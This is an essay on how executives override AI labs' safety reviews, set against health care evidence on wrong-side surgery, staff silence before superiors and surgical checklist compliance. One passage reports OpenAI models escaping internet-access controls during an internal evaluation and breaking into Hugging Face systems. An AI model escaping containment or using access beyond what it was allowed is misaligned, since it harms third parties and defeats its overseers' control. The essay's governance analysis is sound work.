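# Executive override of safety processes at AI labs, and what health care shows about it

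## What does it mean to override a safety process?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, review a new model for dangers before releasing it more widely. An override is a senior person's decision to go ahead with something by overruling, bypassing or skipping a safety process that would have stopped or delayed it. Hospitals have had the same problem for longer. Their rules require surgeons to confirm the patient, the procedure and the side of the body before cutting, but some surgeons skip this check.

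On July 30, 2007, an 86-year-old man came to Rhode Island Hospital in Providence with bleeding on the brain, three days after a fall. His condition worsened, and staff moved him to emergency surgery. A nurse pointed out that neither his medical history nor his consent form stated which side of the head needed the operation. The neurosurgeon, J. Frederick Harrington, filled in the blanks from memory without consulting the CT scan, then cut open the wrong side, according to Freyer's *Doctor to Blame in Wrong-Side Surgery, Panel Says*. Harrington operated on the correct side as soon as he realised his mistake. The patient died a few weeks later from causes the state Health Department considered unrelated, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Series of mistakes led to 3 wrong-side brain surgeries*.

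The counterpart at an AI lab is the release of GPT-4 in India. According to former OpenAI insiders, Microsoft released the model to users there before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft review body, had approved it.

A senior person overrides a safety process when they decide to go ahead with something the process would have stopped or slowed, whether or not the decision breaks a rule. Harrington skipped a step that his profession required, but a chief executive who hears a safety team's objection and releases the model anyway may be following the company's procedures.

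### From training to release

A lab first trains and tests a model in the research stage. The model then moves to internal deployment, where the lab's own staff and systems use it, and later the lab releases it to the public or to selected customers. A release gate is a point where a named person or body must approve a model before it can move to wider use.

OpenAI describes its current version of this path in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. The details here come from a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI monitors its models and keeps them in isolated environments with no internet connection, since it does not yet trust alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work,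 and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, so before this stage it tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, publishes a "system card" of results and has outsiders test the most capable models. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it enters the next stage.

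A lab describes how such a review works in its safety framework, its published rules for when a model's capabilities require safeguards or a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI staff, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold, and recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. High means that the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and the SAG assesses them using a second document, the Safeguards Report. Critical means that the model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.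 A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified them.

For a long time, labs and governments paid most attention to the last gate before public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) said that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", although companies would use the most advanced systems internally first. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls blocking their internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A gate at public release would therefore never have applied to it.

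OpenAI has since argued for even earlier review. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the phase of training in which a model improves by trial and feedback. The company presented this as a standard it was building towards. Its legal compliance document from May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is narrower, applying to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

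### Advice, approval and veto

A reviewer who only advises makes a recommendation, and someone else decides. If the reviewer's approval is required, the action can't go ahead until they agree. If the reviewer has a veto, the action can go ahead unless they refuse. Approval and veto can look the same on an organisation chart. The difference shows only when a reviewer who is busy, uninformed or afraid doesn't respond, which blocks the action under an approval rule but allows it under a veto.

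The SAG only advises on deployments. OpenAI reserves "all final decisions" for its leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. These include the decision to accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, and under the framework the group has no ability to "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's power is more like a veto than an approval, because a release proceeds unless the directors find out about it and act. They get much of their information from the leadership they oversee.

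In the Providence operating room, the nurse could advise the surgeon, but he approved his own plan. In response, the state required the hospital to have a second physician double-check surgery plans (Insurance Journal, 2007), so that the check no longer depended on the surgeon's willingness to listen to a subordinate.

### Six routes of override

The simplest way to override a safety process is to *reject the reviewers' advice*. The SAG could find that the safeguards fall short, and the chief executive could read the finding and release the model anyway. OpenAI's framework permits this, but it should at least leave a record, because the company has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary.

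A leader can avoid unwelcome advice by *declaring the case exempt*, because every safety process covers only some cases. OpenAI's process covers deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report addresses, and it covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. In ambiguous cases, the SAG decides whether a model is covered, which is one of the few questions it settles itself. In hospitals, the usual exemption is for emergencies. Staff at Rhode Island Hospital had been bypassing the standard checks in urgent cases, and after Harrington's error the hospital required the same checks for emergency and elective surgery.

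*Cutting the time for review* leaves the procedure standing and thins out the evidence. Automated tests suit a fast release schedule. The slower work, which OpenAI calls "deep dives", includes laboratory studies, evaluations by outside specialists and expert red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The SAG can ask for a deep dive when the automated results leave it in doubt. If leadership has already fixed a launch date for the following week, the group can still ask, but it will probably have to make its recommendation without the answer. (The framework does contain a fast track, for the opposite situation: a risk that is developing quickly and needs an urgent response.)

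*Rewriting the rule* changes what reviewers have to find. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it does for a deployment. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

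A rewrite can tighten rules as well as loosen them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was revising the framework as its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and that the new monitoring added a compute overhead of about 20%. That overhead suggests OpenAI was not only looking for an easier path. Still, the old text required a halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified sufficient safeguards, so whoever writes the new standard also decides when the halt ends.

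Executives can also override a safety process by *replacing or reorganising the reviewers*. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, and it appoints the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could wait for the terms to run out and appoint other people. Outsiders will find this kind of override hard to identify, since companies reorganise for many reasons. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

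*Punishing the objector* usually comes too late to affect the decision in dispute, but it affects later ones, because colleagues who see someone lose a job or a promotion for objecting learn that the same could happen to them. It can discourage speaking up, which means raising a danger or error with someone in the team or organisation who has the power to act. It can also discourage whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger outside the normal chain of command, to a protected internal channel, a regulator or the public.

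Junior staff often keep quiet even when nobody punishes them for speaking up. One reason is the authority gradient, a difference in power that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one. The term comes from aviation, where it described the relationship between the captain and the co-pilot. Diane Rydrych, a health policy official in Minnesota, described a steep gradient in surgery to the Lawrence Journal-World. She said surgeons are used to being obeyed, and staff keep quiet for fear that the surgeon will yell at them.

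Rhode Island Hospital had three wrong-side brain operations in 2007, and the authority gradient explains some better than others. In January a trainee doctor skipped a checklist that neither the doctor nor the nurse had learned to use, which is a failure of training. In July the nurse spoke up, but the conversation ended because the surgeon was confident. In November a nurse and the chief neurosurgery resident discussed the correct side beforehand, but the resident cut on the other side and the nurse did not intervene. That looks like deference, but the hospital's owner could not say why the mistake happened.

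The authority gradient also affects formal powers. A veto that its holder is afraid to use is no more useful than advice, and perhaps less, because everyone else assumes the check is working. SAG members owe their seats to the people whose plans they assess.

### When an override is justified

Reviewers are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. Excess strictness can be deliberate. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Such a policy will sometimes hold back a harmless model, and a leader with better evidence could be right to release it. Lenient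 reviewers are a reason to let superiors add a stop, but only overcautious reviewers are a reason to let them remove one.

Delay can also do harm. A patient with a brain bleed can die while staff look for paperwork, and defenders can't use a model that is good at finding software flaws until it is cleared. OpenAI therefore asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The time a check takes can be measured, and people under pressure tend to overestimate it. Mary Reich Cooper, chief quality officer of the company that owns Rhode Island Hospital, said staff had skipped the checks because they feared losing minutes that could mean life or death. She also said, Freyer reported, that the steps take little time and that skipping them is rarely justified. The step Harrington skipped was bringing up a scan on a screen.

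An AI evaluation takes far longer than that, but a lab can do much of the work early. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers model the risks, set their thresholds and predict which safeguards they will need before the final training run. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen risks would then remain. On this view, much of the delay that tempts leaders to override the process comes from starting it late.

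The remaining argument is that somebody has to be accountable for the decision. A committee that can block a release indefinitely by never reaching a conclusion isn't accountable for anything, which is the best defence of OpenAI's rule against filibusters. The Rhode Island medical board could suspend Harrington for about two months, its most severe sanction yet for a wrong-site surgery, because the decision had plainly been his. Campos and colleagues want a named "risk owner" for each risk, along with oversight by the company's board and an independent audit function that can challenge decisions free of peer pressure.

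All of this supports a leader who hears the review out, decides openly and records the reasons, but it does not justify quietly classifying a model as exempt or punishing the person who objected.

### Why health care is the comparison

Health care has had to manage senior override for decades. Its hierarchies are steep, so the people best placed to notice a surgeon's mistake are often the least able to stop it, even though it can kill. Its checks, such as surgical checklists, are written down, so an observer can tell when someone skips one. Researchers have also spent decades measuring how often that happens and what follows. AI has no comparable body of evidence, though labs also release models far less often than hospitals repeat their procedures. The medical counts are incomplete. In 2007 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, was receiving about eight reports of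 wrong-site surgery a month, and its chief patient safety officer, Peter Angood, said the true number was probably ten times that. But after the third such error at Rhode Island Hospital, the state fined the hospital $50,000 and ordered it to report every occasion on which a doctor failed to follow the rules, the Lawrence Journal-World reported. For AI labs, information is lacking on a more basic matter than how often people skip checks. Stix and colleagues found a "significant information gap" about how the companies organise the internal use of their own models.

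## Why do people who see a danger stay silent before a superior?

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested whether nurses would obey a dangerous order from a doctor they had never met. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived. Hospital rules forbade nurses to give medication on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. Twenty-one of the 22 began to comply. A hidden observer stopped each of them before the drug, a harmless placebo, reached a patient.

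Hofling's team also described the situation on paper to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because most of this group were students and no impatient doctor was pressing them over the phone. Still, people seem to be poor judges of how they would act under pressure. A safety reviewer who has never had to disappoint a chief executive just before a launch could misjudge their own response just as badly.

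In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Fear explains only part of the result, because nurses who missed the excessive dose had nothing to object to, and those who trusted the doctor's judgment may not have been afraid.

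In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another order for an overdose, and only two prepared to give it. Unlike in Hofling's experiment, the caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Because all three conditions changed together, the experiment can't show which one mattered. A familiar name should make an order more credible, so the drop in compliance probably came from the other two changes. Nurses knew what too much Valium does to a patient, but they could not have known anything about Astroten, a drug Hofling's team had invented.

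There is separate evidence that other people's resistance affects whether someone obeys. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Of the 740 volunteers, 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. Group pressure to disobey was one of eight factors that affected whether they did.

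The results of recent simulations fall between Hofling's and Rank and Jacobson's. According to Simply Psychology, Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had an actor playing a senior physician give a wrong drug order to 48 paediatric resuscitation teams, and 24 teams followed it. Violato and colleagues (2022) had 59 health care students watch a supposed senior anaesthetist fail repeatedly to insert a breathing tube, and 21 of them did not challenge the anaesthetist directly.

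### Is it safe, and will it help?

*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviewed 26 studies and fitted the results to an existing model of when employees speak up. In the model, a person who has seen a danger weighs how safe it is to speak and how likely speaking is to change anything. Speaking seems less safe when the person fears reprisal, open conflict or looking incompetent, and less useful when past warnings have led nowhere. Either judgment can be enough to keep someone quiet, so a nurse with a secure job may still say nothing to a surgeon who never listens.

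A person first has to believe there is a danger. In one of the studies, physicians rated the potential harm in common clinical situations lower than nurses did, and people who saw more harm were more likely to speak up. People also spoke up more readily when the situation was clear. This could be especially difficult at an AI lab, where a worrying test result often has an innocent explanation. An evaluator with a few strange transcripts has a weaker case than a nurse holding a box that states the maximum dose.

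The safety side of this model is close to psychological safety, which the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson defined in 1999 as a shared belief among team members that they can take interpersonal risks, such as questioning a colleague or admitting a mistake. It is a property of the team, so hiring braver people doesn't necessarily produce it. The concept doesn't cover the other half of the model, since members of a friendly team can feel safe and still expect the boss to do nothing.

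People often fear consequences that are smaller and slower than dismissal. In *Facing hierarchy* (Garber, Posner and colleagues, 2022), a trainee obstetrician said that challenging a supervisor "will affect my ability to get a job". Trainees depend on their seniors for years of assessments and references, so speaking up can hurt a trainee's career even if the senior doctor never threatens anyone.

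Silence is also common among people who speak up at other times. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a survey of health care trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, included 771 who had worked in clinical settings. Over the previous month, 88.3% had been concerned about patient safety, and 68.9% had stopped a colleague's mistake. But over a third had kept quiet when they saw a risk. Trainees who rated their workplace as more encouraging were more likely to speak up, although such a survey can't show whether the workplace caused the difference.

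These figures come from health care and do not show how often employees of AI labs keep a concern to themselves. The nearest evidence from the technology industry is a study of technology staff by Carmeli and colleagues. *Psychological Safety as a Mediator of the Relationship Between Inclusive Leadership and Nurse Voice Behaviors and Error Reporting* cites their finding that open and accessible leaders increased psychological safety, which in turn increased engagement in creative work. But offering a new idea is much easier than telling an executive that a model isn't safe to release.

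### Changing the leader or training the junior

Most of the studies that Okuyama and colleagues reviewed relied on interviews and surveys, which record the reasons people give for their silence. Experiments can test what makes people more or less likely to speak up. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), Salazar and colleagues taught 55 medical students to use a surgical simulator on which they had to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged some students with lines such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the others with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later he told every student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did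 not cut.

In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). Salazar's team assigned the students at random and kept the rest of the operation the same, so the surgeon's manner almost certainly caused the difference. But the students had unusually little to lose, because the operation was simulated and they had just learned the rule the surgeon was breaking.

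A similar experiment gave a less encouraging result. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, put 34 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated airway emergency with a consultant who behaved either strictly or openly and made clearly wrong decisions. Trainees with the open consultant scored slightly higher on how well they challenged him (median best score 3.5 against 3.0), but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few trainees, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But both groups challenged the consultant poorly, so an open manner may not be enough. The surgeon in Salazar's experiment had gone further and told students that their opinions mattered.

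The usual alternative is to train people to speak up. Raemer and colleagues tested a 50-minute workshop in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). They randomly assigned 71 anaesthetists from five Boston institutions to take the workshop either before or after a simulation. In the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object. The 35 who took the workshop first did not speak up significantly more often than the other 36 in any of the three events.

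Raemer's trial shows that rank is only one cause of silence. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that just 25% of the trial's participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist. The reasons they gave most often for staying silent were uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and the repercussions they expected. Because the participants were fully qualified, the trial doesn't show that training fails for juniors.

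Other training has worked better. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) also taught anaesthetists phrases and techniques for challenging a colleague, and the participants improved. But the participants had been told in advance that they would have chances to practise speaking up, and the researchers had expected much higher scores as a result. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) found that trainee anaesthetists who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than trainees who received general teamwork training. People can evidently learn what to say, but it is less clear that they will say it on an ordinary working day, when nobody has invited them to.

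O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 programmes that encouraged health care staff to speak up, and found mixed results. They doubted that education alone can change such deep-rooted behaviour. In one programme, new doctors watched videos of senior physicians describing how they had struggled to assert themselves as interns. The new doctors' attitudes to challenging seniors improved, but their behaviour in practical tests did not. In another, nurses watched their own senior staff say that they expected nurses to speak up and would support them. The nurses then drew up action plans, and their survey scores for speaking up rose while a comparison group's did not.

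A workshop can teach junior staff better ways to word an objection, but it barely changes what they expect to happen if they object. The leader largely decides what happens, both to the person who objects and to the plan. This is probably why a few sentences from a surgeon could have more effect than a course. Likewise, an AI lab could send its evaluators on an excellent course and gain little if the same executives still set the launch date before the evaluation and decided promotions afterwards.

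Some front-line staff may stay silent even in hospitals that have taken a strong stance against retaliation, according to *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, a 2025 study of nursing teams.

### Objections that arrive as hints

Many people hint at the danger instead of objecting openly or staying silent. Garber and colleagues ran a simulation in which eight trainee obstetricians saw an abnormal fetal heart tracing that called for an urgent caesarean. A more senior trainee, secretly following instructions, played the supervising physician and refused to act. Some trainees reported the tracing and left the supervisor to interpret it. Some chose and arranged the facts to steer the supervisor towards operating, and others openly pressed for the operation. One trainee described avoiding explicit phrases such as "this baby might die".

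The trainees also found ways to accept the outcome. Some told themselves that half an hour's delay would probably have made no difference. Others felt that once they had passed on the facts, the responsibility belonged to the supervisor. By that standard, a warning can be complete when every fact is on record, even if nobody has said that the plan is dangerous.

In simulations in Ontario, researchers secretly asked 13 obstetricians to make five mistakes each while leading a delivery team, including requesting a drug that is unsafe for a patient with asthma and walking out during a crisis. The obstetricians expected their colleagues to object, but Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022) report in *Maybe I'm not that approachable* that the teams often went along with the mistakes. "Nobody from the team questioned the ridiculousness that I was doing," one obstetrician said afterwards.

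Some team members believed they had spoken up. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* (Taylor, Columbus and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same 13 simulations and found very few direct challenges but many indirect ones. In interviews, staff described asking a question as if for their own education, saying they felt uncomfortable doing a procedure, or reading out a falling heart rate without comment. A nurse might prepare the paperwork for a caesarean that the doctor had not yet ordered. The obstetricians learned only in the discussion afterwards that their colleagues had meant some of these remarks as challenges.

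The obstetricians said they preferred the hints once they understood them. The patient was awake, and an open argument could have frightened her or damaged her trust in the team. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest teaching senior doctors to recognise hints and encouraging juniors to be direct. That seems sensible, but it relies on the person who is making the mistake to notice the hint. One obstetrician acknowledged that hints can fail when the leader is distracted or too tired to think properly, which is also when a leader is more likely to need correcting.

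Staff at an AI lab can soften a warning in writing. An evaluator who thinks a model should not be released might write that "further testing would be valuable". A colleague who knows the evaluator could recognise this as an objection, but an executive reading a summary the night before launch could reasonably take it as a suggestion for testing next month.

The Ontario simulations also changed what some obstetricians thought it meant to be approachable. Many had assumed that it was enough not to shout at or humiliate people. Their colleagues wanted them to be physically present, to think aloud when they were unsure and to discuss their own errors afterwards. One trainee saw an obstetrician who was supposed to be on call driving back into the hospital garage, and said they would not feel comfortable contacting that obstetrician.

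### Four steps to a successful warning

A warning prevents harm only if someone notices the danger and speaks up, and the decision-maker recognizes the warning and acts on it. The whole sequence can be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely. For example, if the four steps have chances of 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones happened, the warning has about a 31% chance of succeeding (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7).

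The table uses invented probabilities to compare ways of improving the result. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Case | Noticed | Voiced | Heard | Acted on | Warning succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 31% |
| Training makes staff more outspoken | 80% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Staff voice every concern they notice | 80% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 45% |
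| The leader invites, understands and acts on warnings | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 58% |

In this example, even perfectly outspoken staff would fail more than half the time. Changing the leader's conduct helps more because it improves three of the four steps. It does little for the first step, where about half of the nurses who complied in Hofling's experiment had already failed.

### Why more reviewers may not help

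An organisation might add reviewers so that one can speak up when another stays silent. This works well if their decisions to speak are independent. If three reviewers have all noticed a danger and each has a 70% chance of speaking up, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that they fear the same boss. On 60% of occasions the boss seems open to bad news, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of speaking up. On the other 40% the boss has made clear that the launch must go ahead, and the chance falls to 40%. Each reviewer still speaks up 70% of the time on average, but all three now stay silent on about 8.7% of occasions, more than three times as often as before. Almost all of that silence comes when the boss is pushing for the launch. On those occasions, there is a 22% chance that nobody speaks up. Even if all three do speak up, a boss who also makes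 the final decision can overrule them all.

Reviewers can also make one another less careful. A workshop report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation lists the bystander effect, in which people hold back because they expect someone else to act, among the barriers to speaking up. Okuyama and colleagues describe a study by Jeffs and colleagues suggesting that professionals may feel less accountable for their own work when they rely on teammates to catch their errors. That study was small and included only three physicians, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

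Colleagues can still help a great deal, as they may have helped Rank and Jacobson's nurses. Some of Garber's trainees looked for allies among the nurses and other doctors before confronting the supervisor. Such allies are most useful when the supervisor has little power over them. Troughton, Mariano and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery*, interviewed 20 staff at a London hospital group and found that people challenged seniors more easily when they had an official remit, specialist expertise or a written policy to cite. A microbiology consultant was willing to correct a surgical team's choice of preventive antibiotics because hierarchy "is only valid if you are within the team". An infection pharmacist was equally comfortable challenging consultants, but thought a junior ward pharmacist without that specialism would find it difficult.

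## What happens to a checklist when the senior person does not want it?

Staff at the London hospitals found it easier to challenge a senior colleague when they could cite a written policy. A checklist should help even more, because it sets out what the junior person should ask and when everyone else should listen. The best-known example is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. Surgical teams go through its 19 items aloud during three pauses. But if a senior surgeon does not want to pause, someone else in the room still has to insist.

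### Three pauses in an operation

The first pause, the sign-in, comes before the anaesthetic and involves at least a nurse and the anaesthetist. They confirm the patient's identity and consent, the procedure and the site, and check that the surgeon has marked the site. They also go through allergies, breathing problems and likely blood loss. Ideally the surgeon is there too, but WHO does not require it.

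The time-out comes just before the first cut and involves the whole team. Everyone gives their name and role, and they agree aloud on the patient, the operation and the place of the incision. The surgeon describes the difficult steps. The team also checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed and that the essential scans are on display. Harrington skipped that last check in Providence the year before the checklist appeared.

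The sign-out happens before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms which procedure the team performed, that no sponges or needles are missing and that the specimens carry the right labels. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse then discuss the patient's recovery.

WHO's manual for hospitals (2009) recommends that one person coordinate all three pauses. This is often the circulating nurse, who moves around the room during the operation, but any clinician can do it. The coordinator "can and should" stop the team from moving on until it has dealt with every step. Each pause therefore works like a release gate that requires the coordinator's approval. The manual also warns that a coordinator who uses this power may "alienate or irritate" colleagues, and advises hospitals to choose the person carefully.

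In an emergency, the manual allows a team to operate without a working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, if the patient would die or lose a limb waiting for one. But the whole team should agree that this is necessary, so on paper a surgeon can't exempt a case alone.

### Eight hospitals and one province

The checklist spread quickly because its first trial went so well. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the checklist was introduced. The death rate fell by almost half. Each hospital had a local investigator in charge, the support of its administration and a visit from the lead researchers.

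A much larger test came later in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. Nearly all of them adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with one after.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
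|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out a benefit close to the one in the pilot hospitals, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a clear result.

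One explanation is that the first trial exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know that researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but the staff knew about the project either way. At one hospital, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and that figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team conversations, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped, or something unrelated to the checklist may have improved.

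The other explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist mainly on paper. Researchers from both studies debated this in 2019 in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, with David Urbach and Justin Dimick opposing Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande. Haynes and Gawande objected that the Ontario study had measured results too soon and had included many minor operations that hardly anyone dies from. About 61% of the operations were outpatient procedures. But among inpatients, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either, so the mix of operations explains little.

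Their better argument is about how hospitals introduced the checklist. Ontario required public reporting but no formal team training, although most of its hospitals ran some educational programme. In Scotland, where a national safety programme supported the checklist, deaths after surgery fell by 39%, but there was no such change among patients who did not have operations. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training. Urbach and Dimick replied that deaths across South Carolina did not fall, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande accepted that teams with the capacity to improve are the most likely to use a checklist well.

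A similar problem affects a Dutch hospital study that Urbach and colleagues discuss. Teams there completed the whole checklist for only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. This could happen even if the checklist did nothing, because teams in a hurry are more likely to skip it, and they are often in a hurry because the patient is in danger. In Ontario, about 4.5% of emergency patients died, more than six times the overall rate.

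The only randomised trial that Urbach and Dimick knew of covered two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and critics have questioned its analysis. The checklist probably does some good where teams use it properly, though much less than the first trial suggested. Ontario's experience indicates that requiring hospitals to report checklist use achieves little.

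### What the record says and what the camera sees

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reported that Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted that figure in an editorial published with the Ontario study.

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) in Copenhagen compared patients' electronic records with video and sound recordings of their operations. The sample was 45 gynaecological operations from 2021. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but 47% according to the video.

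The teams held a time-out before every operation, so an audit that checked only whether one took place would have found full compliance. But the typical time-out lasted about 40 seconds, and on average the team covered fewer than half of its eight items. Teams skipped the sign-out in nine of the operations, although the records showed it missing in only about three.

Møller's team counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they will have missed some silent checks. This is strict, but a silent check gives nobody else the chance to notice a mistake. The staff had also agreed to be filmed, which may have made them behave better than usual.

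In that hospital the circulating nurse ticks the boxes, but surgeons did the talking in 43 of the 45 time-outs. The nurse was therefore signing for whether someone more senior had done a step. Leaving a box empty would put the surgeon's omission on record, so a nurse might tick it anyway.

Hospitals elsewhere have also reported more checklist use than actually took place. Colorado hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues made 854 direct observations at ten of them and found that compliance fell short (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). Haynes and Gawande write that an early mandate in England, introduced without practical support, led to very high rates of documentation but only patchy use.

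Disbelief in the checklist does not seem to be the main reason staff fail to pay attention to it. O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical checklists*, surveyed 107 staff at an Irish hospital where audits showed that teams generally used a checklist. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses mostly agreed strongly that it improved safety and should be mandatory. Yet when asked whether everyone stops and listens while a colleague goes through it, the most common answer in all three groups was "strongly disagree". One reason for anaesthetists was that the check often came while they were busy with the patient's airway. The response rate was only 43%, and staff who cared about the checklist may have been more likely to reply.

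An AI lab's list of completed evaluations is the same kind of record. It can show that staff ran a test, but not that anyone with power over the release considered the result.

### Nurses who can start the checklist but not enforce it

*Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Elam, Louis and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 51 clinicians and administrators in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Forty-three described resistance from influential colleagues such as senior clinicians. Some senior clinicians thought the checklist was meant for hospitals with worse results than their own. A Canadian nurse said the hospital should have won over the surgeons first, since the nurses were already willing.

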